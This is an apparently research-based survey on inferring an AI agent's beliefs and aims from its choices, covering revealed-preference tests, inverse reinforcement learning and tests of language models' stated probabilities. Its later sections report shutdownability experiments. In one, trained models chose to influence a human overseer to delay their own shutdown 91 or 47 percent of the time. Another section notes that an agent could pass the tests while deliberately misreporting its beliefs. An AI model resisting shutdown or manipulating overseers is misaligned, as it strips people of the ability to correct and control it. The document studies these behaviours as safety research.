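Uncertainty about the agent's utilities widens the interval. Suppose she knows only that losing ten parcels at once is as bad for the agent as losing somewhere between 8 and 16 separately. The lower bound falls to 2/16 and the upper bound rises to 4/8, so the credence could be anywhere from 0.125 to 0.5. If the agent might also dislike bridges enough to give up two parcels to avoid one, that dislike alone could explain the two-parcel detour, and the lower bound falls to zero.

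Entries with different losses can help detect such an aversion. Say the van accepts detours that cost up to three parcels when a closure would lose it ten, and up to five when a closure would lose it twenty. With no aversion, these limits imply credences of 0.3 and 0.25. A credence of 0.2 and an aversion worth one parcel fit both limits, since 0.2 × 10 + 1 = 3 and 0.2 × 20 + 1 = 5. But so do a credence of 0.3 and no aversion, if the agent minds each lost parcel after the tenth only two thirds as much as each earlier one. To tell these explanations apart, the investigator has to assume something about the shape of the utility function.

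### What a finite list of choices can test

Economists have worked out how little they need to assume to infer beliefs from choices. *Savage in the Market* (Echenique and Saito, 2015) studies someone who spends a limited budget on payments that depend on which state of the world is true. It assumes that utility is the same function in every state and is concave, so each extra unit of payment adds no more utility than the one before.

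The delivery agent makes choices like this if it divides twenty driver-hours between preparations that deliver parcels only if the bridge is closed and preparations that deliver parcels only if it is open. The price of a parcel is then the number of hours it takes. Suppose the log shows two days with the same traffic report:

| | Hours per parcel if closed | Hours per parcel if open | Parcels secured if closed | Parcels secured if open |
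|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

On Monday the agent could have given up a parcel on the open side to get two more on the closed side. It had fewer parcels on the closed side, so each extra one there was worth at least as much. Since it didn't make this exchange, it must consider an open bridge at least twice as likely as a closed one, and its credence in a closure is at most 1/3. On Tuesday it could have given up four parcels on the closed side for one on the open side, where it had fewer. It didn't, so its credence in a closure is at least 1/5. (This treats parcels as divisible, so that the exchanges can be as small as we like.)

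Comparing the two days raises the lower bound. Write u′(n) for the value of a little more when the agent already has n parcels, and λ for the value of an extra hour on a given day. At the best division of hours, credence times u′ equals λ times the price in each state. On Monday, for example, Cr(p) × u′(6) = λ and (1 − Cr(p)) × u′(7) = 2λ. Because utility is concave, u′(8) is no greater than u′(7), and u′(6) is no greater than u′(3). Therefore

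u′(8) × u′(6) ≤ u′(7) × u′(3)

When we substitute the four equations, both days' values of λ cancel, and the square of the odds on an open bridge is at most 2 × 4. The odds are therefore at most 2.83, and the credence in a closure is at least 0.26. The investigator can place that credence between 0.26 and 0.33 from two days' work, without knowing the agent's utility function.

Echenique and Saito's test uses comparisons in which the credences cancel as well. It takes lists of pairs of quantities the agent chose, with the larger first in each pair. In each list, every state appears first as often as it appears second, and so does every day. For each pair, the test divides the price of the first quantity by the price of the second. If the agent maximizes expected utility, the product of these ratios can't be more than 1. Echenique and Saito also prove that if this holds for every such list,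 some set of nonzero credences and some concave utility function explain all the choices. A computer can check this condition quickly by linear programming.

Suppose that on Tuesday parcels had taken one hour each in both states, and the agent had secured 11 for a closed bridge and 9 for an open one. It would then have to give a closure a probability of at least 1/2, which contradicts Monday's limit of 1/3. The test pairs Monday's 7 with 6 and Tuesday's 11 with 9, and the product of the price ratios is 2/1 × 1/1 = 2.

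That contradiction depends on assuming that utility is state-independent. Echenique and Saito also give a weaker test for agents whose utility varies with the state. It compares only quantities in the same state, and the contradictory log passes it. The stronger test still can't detect the agent that counts every closure-day parcel double.

Even if the assumption is true, a finite log of choices is consistent with a range of credences. Kübler and Polemarchakis (2017), in *Supplement to "The Identification of Beliefs from Asset Demand"*, prove that under certain conditions the recovered beliefs converge on the true ones as the observed prices and incomes fill in a continuous region. The main condition is that any change in the investor's beliefs would change at least one of his purchases. Kubler and Polemarchakis (2015), in *The identification of beliefs from asset demand*, point out that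 this can fail even in the simple case of an investor with a single risky asset, no later income and logarithmic utility from consumption. He invests the same fraction of his wealth whatever he believes about the asset's return. A higher return makes each pound he invests grow more, but it also makes him richer, so each further pound adds less to his utility, and with logarithmic utility the two effects cancel exactly.

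### People fail the exact tests

Real choices rarely pass such tests perfectly. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of 1/3, but not how the other two shared the remaining 2/3. Only 20 subjects made choices that a sensible utility function could fully explain, and none fitted expected utility with equal probabilities. The researchers therefore measured how much the budgets would have to shrink for the inconsistencies to disappear. For 28.6 percent of the subjects, shrinking the budgets by less than a tenth was enough to make their choices fit expected utility. Allowing unequal credences made little difference. In a companion experiment, subjects who knew all three probabilities did about as well, so the unknown odds were probably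 not the main difficulty.

*Decision Making under Uncertainty* (Echenique, Imai and Saito, 2019) reports a similar experiment in which most people responded to prices in the direction that expected utility theory predicts, but not strongly enough to satisfy the theory. An investigator who threw out every log that failed the exact test would have hardly anyone left to study.

Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, proposes using Echenique and Saito's test on language models and gives a measure of how badly a model fails. The measure ignores a comparison unless the larger quantity exceeds the smaller by a large enough factor, and the penalty depends on how large that factor must be for the contradictions to vanish. In the contradictory log, we have to ignore the comparison between 7 and 6, so the penalty is 1 − 6/7, or about 0.14. The tester needs no correct answers to compute this and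 can generate as many choice problems as she likes. Andrews suggests giving the model a fixed role throughout each set of problems, since it may not make sense to expect a forecaster and a gardener to agree. He also suggests counting it as a failure if rewording a problem changes the choice. As of August 2026, he knew of no such test on a language model. Passing would show only that some credences fit the model's choices, and those credences could be absurd.

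### Inferring credences and aims together

A statistical approach allows for mistakes from the start. It assumes that the agent is more likely to choose an option the higher its expected utility:

Pr(agent chooses A) = exp(β × EU(A)) / (sum of exp(β × EU) over all the options)

With β = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as β grows it chooses the best option more reliably. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026) observes that a language model picks its next word by a formula of this shape, with its internal scores in place of β × EU. The investigator lists possible combinations of credence and utility, gives each a prior probability, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule when she sees a choice.

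On the original routes, the van delivers seven parcels by the ring road, or ten over the bridge if it is open and two if it is closed. β is 1 per parcel. The agent's credence in a closure is either 0.05 or 0.5, and it has either no aversion to bridges or one worth four parcels. The investigator considers the higher credence 20 percent likely, because closures are rare, and the aversion 10 percent likely. On the first morning, the van takes the ring road. On the second morning, the traffic report is the same, but a side street would let the van deliver six parcels if the bridge is closed. The van takes the ring road again.

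| Credence in closure | Aversion | Prior probability | Chance of ring road on first morning | Probability after first morning | After second morning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | none | 0.72 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.03 |
| 0.5 | none | 0.18 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 0.05 | 4 parcels | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 0.5 | 4 parcels | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0.07 | 0.18 |

After the first morning, the investigator thinks a credence of 0.5 is the most likely explanation. She changes her mind after the second morning, because a closure would now delay the van less, so worry about a closure is a weaker explanation for the detour. Her probability of an aversion has risen from 0.1 to 0.64.

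Her conclusions depend partly on her priors. If she had started with even odds on the aversion, her probability that the agent's credence was 0.5 would have been 0.33 after the first morning instead of 0.57. Observing more varied mornings would reduce the priors' influence, except on whether the agent thinks a closure is likely or cares more about it, which only the prior can settle.

The noise also helps with identification, because the formula turns the frequency of a choice into a measure of how much better the agent considers it. Repetition therefore counts as evidence, though it added nothing to the simple bounds. If the van took the ring road on a hundred mornings exactly like the first, the investigator would become almost certain of the last row, which began at 2 percent, because that combination makes the van most likely to take the ring road. But a network that always gives the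 same output for the same input would produce the same log with any of the last three combinations, so the hundred mornings would give her no more evidence than the first.

She can't learn the scale of the utilities separately from β. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that choices depend only on their product, so an agent with doubled utilities and half the β would behave identically. This doesn't distort the inferred credence, but using one β for every morning would if the agent's choices were noisier on some mornings, for instance when the map was complicated.

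### Three early methods

Cognitive scientists developed this kind of joint inference to explain how people work out what someone else is thinking. In 2017 Chris Baker, Julian Jara-Ettinger, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum published an experiment in which people watched animations of a hungry student looking for a food truck. In one animation he walks past a Korean truck, sees a Lebanese truck behind a building, and turns back to the Korean one. Most viewers conclude that he wanted a third truck, the Mexican one, and thought it might be behind the building. Baker and his colleagues built a model that computes how a nearly rational student would walk given each combination of desires and initial beliefs, then uses the path he took to update the probability of each combination. The model's estimates closely matched the viewers' ratings of his desires and beliefs. This is evidence about how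 people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that their interpretations are right.

The observer in that example relies heavily on knowing what the student could see and when, which tells her which steps he took in ignorance. An observer who assumes that the agent sees everything leaves false beliefs out of the calculation and has to infer only the agent's goal and any facts that the agent can see but the observer can't. *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024), which uses a similar formula, makes this simplification. An observer who wrongly made the same assumption about the delivery van would take a detour around an open bridge as evidence that the bridge was closed.

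Reddy, Dragan and Levine addressed mistaken beliefs directly in *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018). Someone who keeps crashing in a video game may want to land safely but misunderstand how the controls work. Their method looks for the beliefs about the game's physics that would make the person's actions sensible. They tested it in simulations and with 12 people playing a game in which they had to land a spacecraft. After estimating what a player expected each action to do, the program could replace the action with one that had that effect, which improved the players' landings. The method first learns the beliefs from tasks in which the goal is known, so if a player were crashing on purpose, it could wrongly infer that he misunderstood the game's physics.

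*Inverse Rational Control* (2018) infers an agent's aims and beliefs together when the agent can observe only part of its environment and must estimate the rest. The researchers simulated an animal that looks for food without knowing when it will be available. The animal chooses the best actions given its assumptions about the food, which may be wrong, and the method searches for the assumptions and rewards that make its behaviour most likely. The method recovered both from the simulated behaviour. This is a fair test of the mathematics, but the simulated animals did choose optimally given their assumptions, and the observer knew which assumptions might be wrong. It's possible that neither condition holds for a real animal or a trained network.

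Later researchers have found situations where it is reasonable to treat the aim as known. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 review of methods for inferring preferences and beliefs, describes research that estimated what professional tennis players believe about how different serves affect their chance of winning. This is possible because we can assume that the players want to win. If a tired player were saving her energy, the same method would lead us to conclude that she overestimated her chance of winning with soft serves.

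### Mistaking one error for another

Most inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's aims from its behaviour, assumes that the agent's beliefs about the effects of its actions are correct. Under this assumption, an observer mistakes a false belief for an unusual aim. Suppose the bridge is closed on 30 percent of mornings, but the agent's credence that it is closed is 0.6. The agent values the bridge route at 10 − 8 × 0.6, or 5.2 parcels, and takes the ring road whenever that route delivers more. An observer who assumes that the agent knows the true rate values the bridge route at 7.6, so she attributes the difference of 2.4 parcels to an aversion to bridges. Her model fits the log perfectly. Then, on a morning when the ring road delivers eight parcels, the city puts up a reliable sign showing that the bridge is open. She predicts that the van will take the ring road, since 10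 − 2.4 is less than 8, but it takes the bridge.

Collecting more of the same data wouldn't have corrected her. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even when the observer knows exactly what the agent believes, behaviour in one environment is consistent with a whole family of rewards, however much of it she records. Give each state s an arbitrary score h(s), and replace the reward r(s, a) for taking action a in that state by

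r(s, a) + γ × (expected score of the next state) − h(s)

where γ is the weight the agent puts on the next step compared with this one. Along any route, the agent collects each score on arriving and pays it back on leaving, so the scores don't change which route is best. But the expected score of the next state depends on how likely the agent thinks each next state is. If that changes, two rewards that had explained the log equally well may predict different routes. According to the 2026 review, observing the agent in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines the reward up to a constant. The observer would still have to know what the agent believed about both.

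An observer who allows for false beliefs but assumes good planning can make the opposite mistake. Suppose the van's planner looks only as far as noon. By then the van can deliver five parcels by the ring road but only four by the bridge, even if the bridge is open. An open bridge would let it make up the difference in the afternoon. The agent takes the ring road although it is sure that the bridge is open. If the observer thinks the agent plans for the whole day, she will infer that its credence in a closure is at least 3/8. She may then report that the agent has a false belief when it only has a short planning horizon.

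The observer can expose this error if she can change the afternoon's orders. Adding four afternoon parcels to the open-bridge route raises its total to 14. An agent with a credence of 0.5 would then expect eight parcels from the bridge and would switch to it, but the short-sighted van stays on the ring road. To keep her explanation, the observer has to raise her estimate of the van's credence to at least 7/12, and she has to raise it again with each further batch of afternoon parcels. If her estimate keeps rising while the van's evidence stays the same, that is a good sign that her model of the planner is wrong.

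Such errors in the model of how an agent chooses can matter even when they are small. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites results as showing that a wrong model almost always leads to a wrong reward and that, where actions vary continuously, even a tiny error in the model can lead to an enormous one in the reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's result rules out inferring the planner and the aims together without further assumptions, so *Supervised Reward Inference* proposes learning from examples how behaviour goes with reward. The developer of the delivery agent could try something similar for credences. She could train many small agents in simulators with different closure rates, record how each one drives, and fit a program that predicts the closure rate from the routes. This would reveal what the original agent believes only if the small agents had learned the rates they trained on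 and the original made the same kinds of planning mistakes as they do.

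## What fixes a choice the agent has never faced

Ramsey defined a credence by what an agent would choose among certain conditional options, whether or not anyone ever offers them. This seems to raise no problem for people. Someone who has never bet on rain has often decided whether to carry an umbrella, and we expect her to bring the same opinion to the bet. A trained agent may have no such opinion to bring, because training adjusted its choices in the situations it met. The delivery agent never met a wager, so it isn't clear what makes it true that it would choose one way rather than another when a tester offers it a wager that yields ten parcels if the bridge is closed.

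### Two policies with the same training record

Suppose the agent's input includes a line for notices from the depot, and this line was blank on every simulated day. The ring road always delivered seven parcels, and the bridge route delivered ten or two. Suppose also that two policies choose the same route whenever that line is blank. Given this morning's traffic reports, both cross the bridge, which suggests that their credence in a closure is below 3/8.

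The tester then writes an offer on the notice line. The agent can have some number of parcels for certain, or ten parcels if the bridge is closed and none if it is open. One policy, the linked policy, works out its answer from the same internal estimate that it uses to choose routes, and is indifferent at three parcels. The other, the unlinked policy, has no such connection and happens to switch at six. Ramsey's formula therefore gives the linked policy a credence of 0.3 that the bridge is closed, and the unlinked policy a credence of 0.6.

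Training could not have favoured either policy, since both drove the same routes and earned the same score. An unlinked policy could easily arise because the usual training algorithms adjust each connection in a network in proportion to the signal passing through it. A blank line sends no signal, so its connections keep roughly the random values they started with. If the developer reran the training and changed only those starting values, she would get an agent that drove the same way but bet differently. She might get the linked policy by starting with a network that had already learned to handle offers.

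The two policies would make different choices here, but we can't tell from their training records what those choices would be. This differs from the problem of state-dependent utility, which remains even when a tester knows every choice the agent would make among bets on the bridge. Friedl and colleagues point out that knowing an agent's model of the world helps us predict what it will do in new conditions, because we can work out which decisions the agent would consider best. But if we define the agent's credence by what it would do in those conditions, we have to know its behaviour before we can know its credence.

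### Three possible answers

One answer is that an agent's disposition in a choice it has never faced is as real as any other. A policy is a mathematical function, so there is a fact about what it would output for any input. Thornley defines preference by such dispositions, so that an agent prefers X to Y if it would always choose X when offered both, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. He doesn't claim that this is all we ordinarily mean by "preference", since he is concerned only with how the agent behaves.

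This reasonably describes what the unlinked policy would do, but it is a poor account of what the policy believes. If the tester reworded her offer, the new words would pass through other untrained connections, and the policy might switch at one parcel instead of six. Its credence about the bridge would then be different for every wording. A credence of 0.6 would also make it irrational for the policy to drive over the bridge, as it is now doing.

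We might say instead that an agent has no exact credence where training left its choices open. On this view, the only fact about either policy's credence is that it is below 3/8. Behaviour can sometimes show such indeterminacy. Thornley distinguishes indifference, in which any improvement to one option makes the agent choose it, from a preferential gap, in which the agent keeps choosing at random after some improvements. An agent that chose at random between the bridge bet and any number of certain parcels from two to five would have a gap, and Ramsey's procedure would find no single switching point. But the unlinked policy switches cleanly at six, so its behaviour looks exact even though only chance fixed the number.

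It is also hard to say where training left the choices open. This morning's combination of orders and reports probably never occurred in the simulator. If every new situation made a credence indeterminate, the agent would have almost no credences. To avoid this, we have to say which new situations are similar enough to the old ones, and that depends on how the network handles them. The linked policy uses the same estimate to bet and to choose a route, so the two choices are similar for that policy. It would be odd to deny that it has a credence of 0.3 merely because nobody trained it to bet.

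A better answer is that an untrained disposition counts only if differently framed options yield the same credence. The tester could present the bet as a bonus, as insurance against a closure, or as a choice between two new routes. The linked policy would give 0.3 each time, while the unlinked policy might give 0.6, 0.1 and 0.8. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes a similar test, which infers a single hidden belief from some of a language model's responses and checks how well it predicts the rest. One version uses the model's answers about probabilities to predict its decisions, and another does the reverse. The method is also fitted to two of three framings and tested on the third, and fitted to two subject areas and tested on another.

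A policy that always switched halfway up any list of offers would give 0.5 in every framing, so agreement between framings is not enough. The tester should also change the evidence. A report of police cars at the bridge should raise the inferred credence that it is closed by the same amount in every framing, and should make the van more likely to take the ring road. This check would also expose an agent that satisfies Thornley's Neutrality+, because evidence about when it will be shut down doesn't change its bets about the timing. However, the check would miss an agent that counts parcels double on days the bridge is closed.

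### The argument from ruinous bets

Thornley's proposal depends on how agents would treat bets they will probably never face. He wants agents that choose at random between lives of different lengths, which raises the worry that they will also choose at random between resisting and allowing shutdown. He replies that competent agents never choose between lives of definite lengths. Resisting might bring a 1 percent chance of early shutdown and a 99 percent chance of late shutdown, and allowing it might bring the reverse, but shutdown could come early or late under either option. His other conditions then imply that the agent won't give up anything to change those chances.

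The reply assumes that a competent agent gives every possible shutdown time a positive probability, whatever it does. Thornley offers two reasons. One is that an agent can never revise a credence of zero by conditioning on evidence. If the agent gives a noon shutdown no credence, then for any evidence E

Cr(noon given E) = Cr(noon and E) / Cr(E) = 0

because "noon and E" cannot be more likely than "noon". Even if God announced that shutdown would come at noon, the agent would not believe it.

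His other reason is that such an agent would accept ruinous bets. Suppose that it gains g parcels if shutdown comes in the evening and loses L parcels if it comes at noon. Its expected gain is

(1 − Cr(noon)) × g − Cr(noon) × L

If the agent's credence is zero, this equals g no matter how large L is. So the agent would risk everything it had for a single parcel, and Thornley concludes that it would not be competent.

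This shows what we should think of an agent that would accept the bet. It doesn't show that training produces agents that would refuse, because training almost never offers such bets. Thornley does appeal to training when he defends another of his conditions, that an agent with no preference between two outcomes won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. He imagines a coffee-fetching agent that bribes a barista to improve its chance of getting the right-hand of two identical cups. The bribe wastes the user's money, so training would discourage it. Chances to waste money like this could easily come up in training, unlike chances to stake everything on the time of shutdown.

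Adding ruinous bets to the simulator might make things worse. Suppose the real chance of a noon shutdown is one in a million, and a bet gains one parcel if there is no noon shutdown but loses two million if there is. An agent with the correct credence refuses the bet because it expects to lose about one parcel, while an agent with a credence of zero accepts. If the developer offers the bet on each of 100,000 simulated days, there is about a 90 percent chance that no noon shutdown happens. In that case, the agent with a credence of zero finishes with 100,000 extra parcels, and training favours it.

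The point about evidence is stronger for events that sometimes happen in the simulator. An agent that could never come to expect a closure would do badly on one simulated day in twenty, so training would correct it. Training can't make this correction for events that never happen in the simulator. The network's design may help, since many networks calculate probabilities with a formula that cannot give exactly zero. But a positive probability can still be so small that the agent would accept any bet against the event that anyone could actually offer.

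We can only hope that an agent that weighs chances against stakes in ordinary cases will do the same in extreme ones. This is plausible for an agent like the linked policy. But the unlinked policy could give noon a substantial probability in its forecasts and still accept a ruinous bet, because nothing connects its forecasts to its bets. Thornley assumes "a plausible link between probabilities and betting dispositions", but it is uncertain whether that link holds for bets outside training.

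### Bounds on behaviour in new environments

Even an agent that uses the same beliefs in every choice can be hard to predict in new conditions. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, work out how much an observer could infer about such an agent. They assume the following:

- The agent chooses as though it had a causal model of the world.
- The model is right about what each decision leads to in the training environment. Bellot and his co-authors call this grounding.
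- The agent picks the decision with the highest expected utility according to its model.
- The observer sees the agent's utility, on a scale from 0 to 1, and has data on the results of every decision.

Their main example is a medical system that chooses between two treatments, which we can call A and B. There are five equally common types of patient. Two types have a certain blood-pressure reading and three do not. A new drug then gives everyone that reading. Two models of the world fit the training data perfectly, but disagree about what happens next:

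| | Patients who do well on A | Patients who do well on B |
|---|---|---|
| In training, on both models | 40% | 60% |
| With the new drug, on one model | 20% | 80% |
| With the new drug, on the other model | 80% | 40% |

An observer can't tell which model the system has, so she can't tell which treatment it will choose.

The range of possibilities follows from counting types. Among the two types that already had the reading, A works for one and B works for both, which puts B ahead by 0.2. Nobody has seen how the other three types respond when they have the reading. A model could imply that B works for all three and A for none, or the reverse, which moves the comparison by 0.6 in either direction. The system may therefore believe that B is better by as much as 0.8 or worse by as much as 0.4. In general, if the agent knows nothing else about the patient,

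B's advantage ≥ Pr(reading and success, on B) + Pr(reading and failure, on A) − 1

which here is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1, or −0.4. The observer can rule out A only if the right side is above zero. If the treatments don't affect the reading, that requires more than half of the training cases to have had it.

The bridge was closed on only one simulated day in twenty. Suppose the city now closes it for a parade, and each day counts as a success or a failure. Even if the ring road succeeded and the bridge route would have failed on every closure day in training, the formula gives a lower bound of only 0.05 + 0.05 − 1, or −0.9, on the ring road's advantage. The agent might believe that storms caused both the closures and the failures, and that vans can get through a closed bridge in good weather. So the observer can't rule out that the van will drive to a bridge it knows is closed.

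The bounds get tighter if the agent's model is also right about other environments in which someone has changed some of the same variables. This fits with Richens and Everitt's theorem about agents that keep choosing well after many different changes. But Bellot and colleagues prove that if the agent learns only that something about a variable has changed, and not how, its past behaviour rules out nothing.

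Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the medical system's model of the training environment may be off by up to 0.1, the system could believe that B is worse by as much as 0.55 or better by as much as 0.88. The system might also have learned its own measure of health. If that measure agrees with the official one in at least 90 percent of the cases that the official one counts as successes, the system could believe that B is worse by as much as 0.64 or better by as much as 0.82. If the observer knows nothing about how the two measures are related, the observer can't rule out any possibility.

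*World Models in Pieces* (2026) warns of a related problem in recovering a model from a policy. If we don't know that an agent is competent at a set of goals in the real environment, we can construct a false model in which the same policy would perform well. The recovered model may then only rationalize the agent's behaviour, and we would need an independent check to find out whether it does.

### Whether trained choices carry over

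These bounds describe what an agent might do in a new setting, so researchers have to train and test agents to find out what they actually do. Thornley's proposal has led to such experiments, though they concern patterns of random choice rather than credences.

In Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, simple agents collect coins in small grids. A button in each grid delays shutdown, which usually lets the agent reach a more valuable coin. To train agents to choose at random between early and late shutdown, the researchers run the same grid many times and reduce the reward for repeating a choice. They multiply the reward on run i by

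λ^(a − (i − 1)/k)

where λ is a number between 0 and 1, a is how many earlier runs ended at the same time, and k is the number of possible times. With λ at 0.9 and two possible times, an agent that has ended late twice gets 0.9 of the normal reward for ending late again and 1.11 times the normal reward for ending early. It cannot remember the earlier runs, so it can't simply alternate. The researchers prove that the best policy picks each time equally often and then collects as many coins as it can in that time.

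Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether this pattern holds on grids the agents had never seen. They trained neural networks on 976 grids with two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms, PPO and A2C, then tested them on 200 grids with new layouts. "Neutrality" measures how evenly an agent divides its choices between shutdown times. With two times, it is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always picks the same one. "Usefulness" is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the shutdown time it chose. Ordinary agents got rewards only for coins.

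| | Neutrality in training | Neutrality on new grids | Usefulness on new grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary reward | 0 | 0 | 0.67 |
| PPO, new reward | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| A2C, ordinary reward | 0 | 0 | 0.64 |
| A2C, new reward | 0.84 | 0.77 | 0.74 |

Most of the pattern carried over. An agent that split its choices about 79 to 21 in every grid would have a neutrality of 0.75. But the 0.75 here is an average, so choices may have been split evenly in some grids and not split in others.

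The variety of the training grids greatly affected how randomly the agents chose on new grids. In a shorter experiment, PPO agents trained on only 34 grids reached a neutrality of 0.85 in training but 0.52 on new grids. When the researchers added reflected, rotated and shifted versions to make 976 grids, neutrality was 0.80 in training and 0.81 on new grids. An observer who saw only the training scores would have expected the agents trained on 34 grids to choose at least as randomly on new grids as those trained on 976.

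Cullen and colleagues also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, on 400 written descriptions of similar choices. The coins were worth at most 25 in training and at least 30 in the 1,000 test descriptions. The model's neutrality in the test was above 0.96, and it always took the best coin available for the shutdown time it chose.

Another test used 100 new prompts that differed more from the training. In these, the model could influence a human overseer to make late shutdown more likely. In one prompt, leaving the overseer alone gave a 90 percent chance of early shutdown with 21 coins and a 10 percent chance of late shutdown with 46. Influencing the overseer gave a 25 percent chance of early shutdown with 8 coins and a 75 percent chance of late shutdown with 30. Influence has the higher expected total, 24.5 coins against 23.5. Models trained in the ordinary way chose influence 91 percent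 of the time, and models trained with the new reward chose it 47 percent.

The drop is large, but Thornley's theory predicts a rate of zero. Leaving the overseer alone gives more coins whether shutdown comes early or late, so an agent that won't give up coins to change the time of shutdown should always do so. A rate of 47 percent in 100 prompts is close to chance. Perhaps the model had learned to choose at random whenever its options concerned different shutdown times, and did so here too. Thornley had originally worried about this, and the prompt had told the model that both times were possible whichever option it chose. Cullen and colleagues leave a direct test of Neutrality+ to future work.

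### Measuring a credence or installing one

The tester could try to close the gap by adding bets on the bridge to the simulator and continuing the training. If she settles them by whether the simulated bridge is closed, which happens on 30 percent of mornings with reports like today's, the unlinked policy will learn to switch at three parcels. If she settles them by a random draw that counts as a closure 60 percent of the time, it will learn to switch at six, and its driving may not change. Either way, the credence she measures afterwards will be the number she trained into it.

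This defeats the purpose of measurement, though for some other purposes it is what a developer wants. Thornley, for example, sets the scale of his Ramsey Yardstick by training and doesn't claim to discover how much the agent already valued anything. Training on bets can also spoil the measurement for the linked policy, because the same estimate determines both its bets and its routes. If it learns from the bets that closures are more common than it thought, the tester has changed the credence she wanted to measure.

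A better plan is to train the agent to bet on other things, such as tunnels, the depot's stock and the level of the river, and withhold every bet on the bridge. She would then offer bridge bets to copies that had never seen one. If the agent has learned to bet by using the estimates it already has, its bets should agree with its routes. Its matching probability for a closure should be below 3/8 on mornings when it crosses the bridge and above 3/8 when it takes the ring road. She needs many mornings with different reports, since even a random number would often fall on the right side of 3/8. She should also compare the agent's routes before and after this training, because a change could mean that its estimate had changed.

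The results from Cullen and colleagues suggest that she should use many kinds of proposition, since agents trained on few grids followed the pattern much less well in new grids. But variety won't remove an error that all the bets share. If she paid out on tunnel bets as if tunnels closed twice as often as they do, the agent might learn to double its estimates whenever it bets. It would then match a bridge bet at 0.6 while choosing its route using an estimate of 0.3. She can check for this by training several copies with different payouts. If the copies make different bridge bets but choose the same routes, the bets reflect the payouts she chose.

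Options withheld from the method that infers an agent's beliefs may still have appeared in the agent's training. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* withholds some of a language model's responses from the statistical method that infers its belief. Predicting those responses well would show that one number can summarize many of the model's responses, but the model may still have learned to give matching answers from similar questions in training. To rule that out, a tester would need to know what the training data contained or control the training herself.

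## Whether language models act on the probabilities they state

A tester can ask a language model how likely it is that the bridge is closed, which she couldn't do with the original route planner. If the model also chooses its routes by the probability it states, she hardly needs bets or lotteries. But the stated probability might have no connection to the route the model chooses. Several groups of researchers have looked for that connection by comparing what models state with what they decide, mostly on medical cases and forecasting questions.

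### Two tests that need no utility function

In *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, Yamin and colleagues gave a model evidence about a patient and asked how likely the patient was to have a certain condition. In a separate context, they gave it the same evidence and asked for a decision. They then asked whether a roughly rational agent that believed the stated probabilities could have made those decisions. This comparison puts into practice Herrmann and Levinstein's requirement that an agent use its beliefs.

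They made no assumption about what the model values, and allowed it to choose partly at random. Write q_a for the probability that the agent takes action a. The agent sets these probabilities to maximize

(the sum of q_a × EU(a) over all the actions) − C(q)

where C is a penalty that can, for example, discourage the agent from always taking the same action. One version of C gives the exponential formula that the investigator applied to the depot's log. Another penalizes departures from a default policy, as developers often do when they train language models.

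The first test checks for conditional independence. It applies Wilder's standard that a belief should summarize all the information an agent has about what it doesn't know. The evidence affects this agent's choices only through its credence, so if the stated probability is that credence, the action should add no information about the truth beyond what the stated probability provides.

Suppose the van's planner states a 0.3 probability that the bridge is closed on each of 1,000 mornings, and the bridge is closed on 300 of them. The van takes the ring road on 180 of the closed mornings and 140 of the open ones. An observer who knows only the stated probability should put the chance of a closure at 0.3 every morning. If she also sees the route, she should put it at 0.56 when the van takes the ring road (180 of 320) and 0.18 when it takes the bridge (120 of 680). The planner's choices therefore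 reveal more about the bridge than its stated probability does, and using them lowers the average squared error of her predictions by 15 percent.

Unusual utilities rarely explain such a failure. An agent that counts parcels delivered on closure days double would pass, as would one with a constant aversion to bridges, because the proof allows any utility that depends on the action and the true state, as well as some kinds of risk aversion. The exception is a utility that depends on the evidence. If the agent disliked crossing the bridge in fog, and fog often closed the bridge, it would detour more often when the bridge was closed, but because of the fog rather than any belief about closures. Yamin and colleagues exclude such utilities because they could explain any behaviour. A failure also doesn't show that the model is hiding something, since a planner that rounded its credence to the nearest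 tenth before stating it could fail too.

Passing the test proves little by itself. An agent that stated random numbers and took random actions would pass, because its actions would carry no information about anything. Yamin and colleagues therefore add a monotonicity test, which checks whether choices shift consistently as the stated probability rises. With two routes, the van should never become less likely to take the ring road as its stated probability of a closure rises. With more than two actions, let d_a be how much more action a is worth if the proposition is true than if it is false. Then

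the sum of q_a × d_a over all the actions

should never fall as the stated probability rises. The tester doesn't know the values of d_a, so she uses linear programming to check whether any values would work.

Yamin and colleagues prove that an agent's behaviour passes both tests exactly when it matches that of some roughly rational agent who believes the stated probabilities. Without assumptions about utility, reports and choices can't establish more than this. But a planner that always stated half its credence would pass, because the halved number carries the same information and its choices would still move in the right direction. A sufficiently sophisticated agent could also pass while deliberately misreporting its beliefs.

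### How far four models fell short

The researchers used four diagnostic tasks. Two drew on patient records, one for heart disease and one for diabetes. The other two drew on models of fever and crying in children that a paediatrics expert had built. Each task had 200 cases, and each case was repeated five times. The language model could diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

In all 16 combinations of model and task, a statistical test detected information in the decision that the stated probability had left out. To judge how much, the researchers measured how far knowing the decision reduced the error in predicting the patient's condition, as with the van:

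| Model | Average reduction in error over four tasks | Reduction for heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 9.9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 5.1% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 18.4% |
| Llama-4 Scout | 15.2% | 14.6% |

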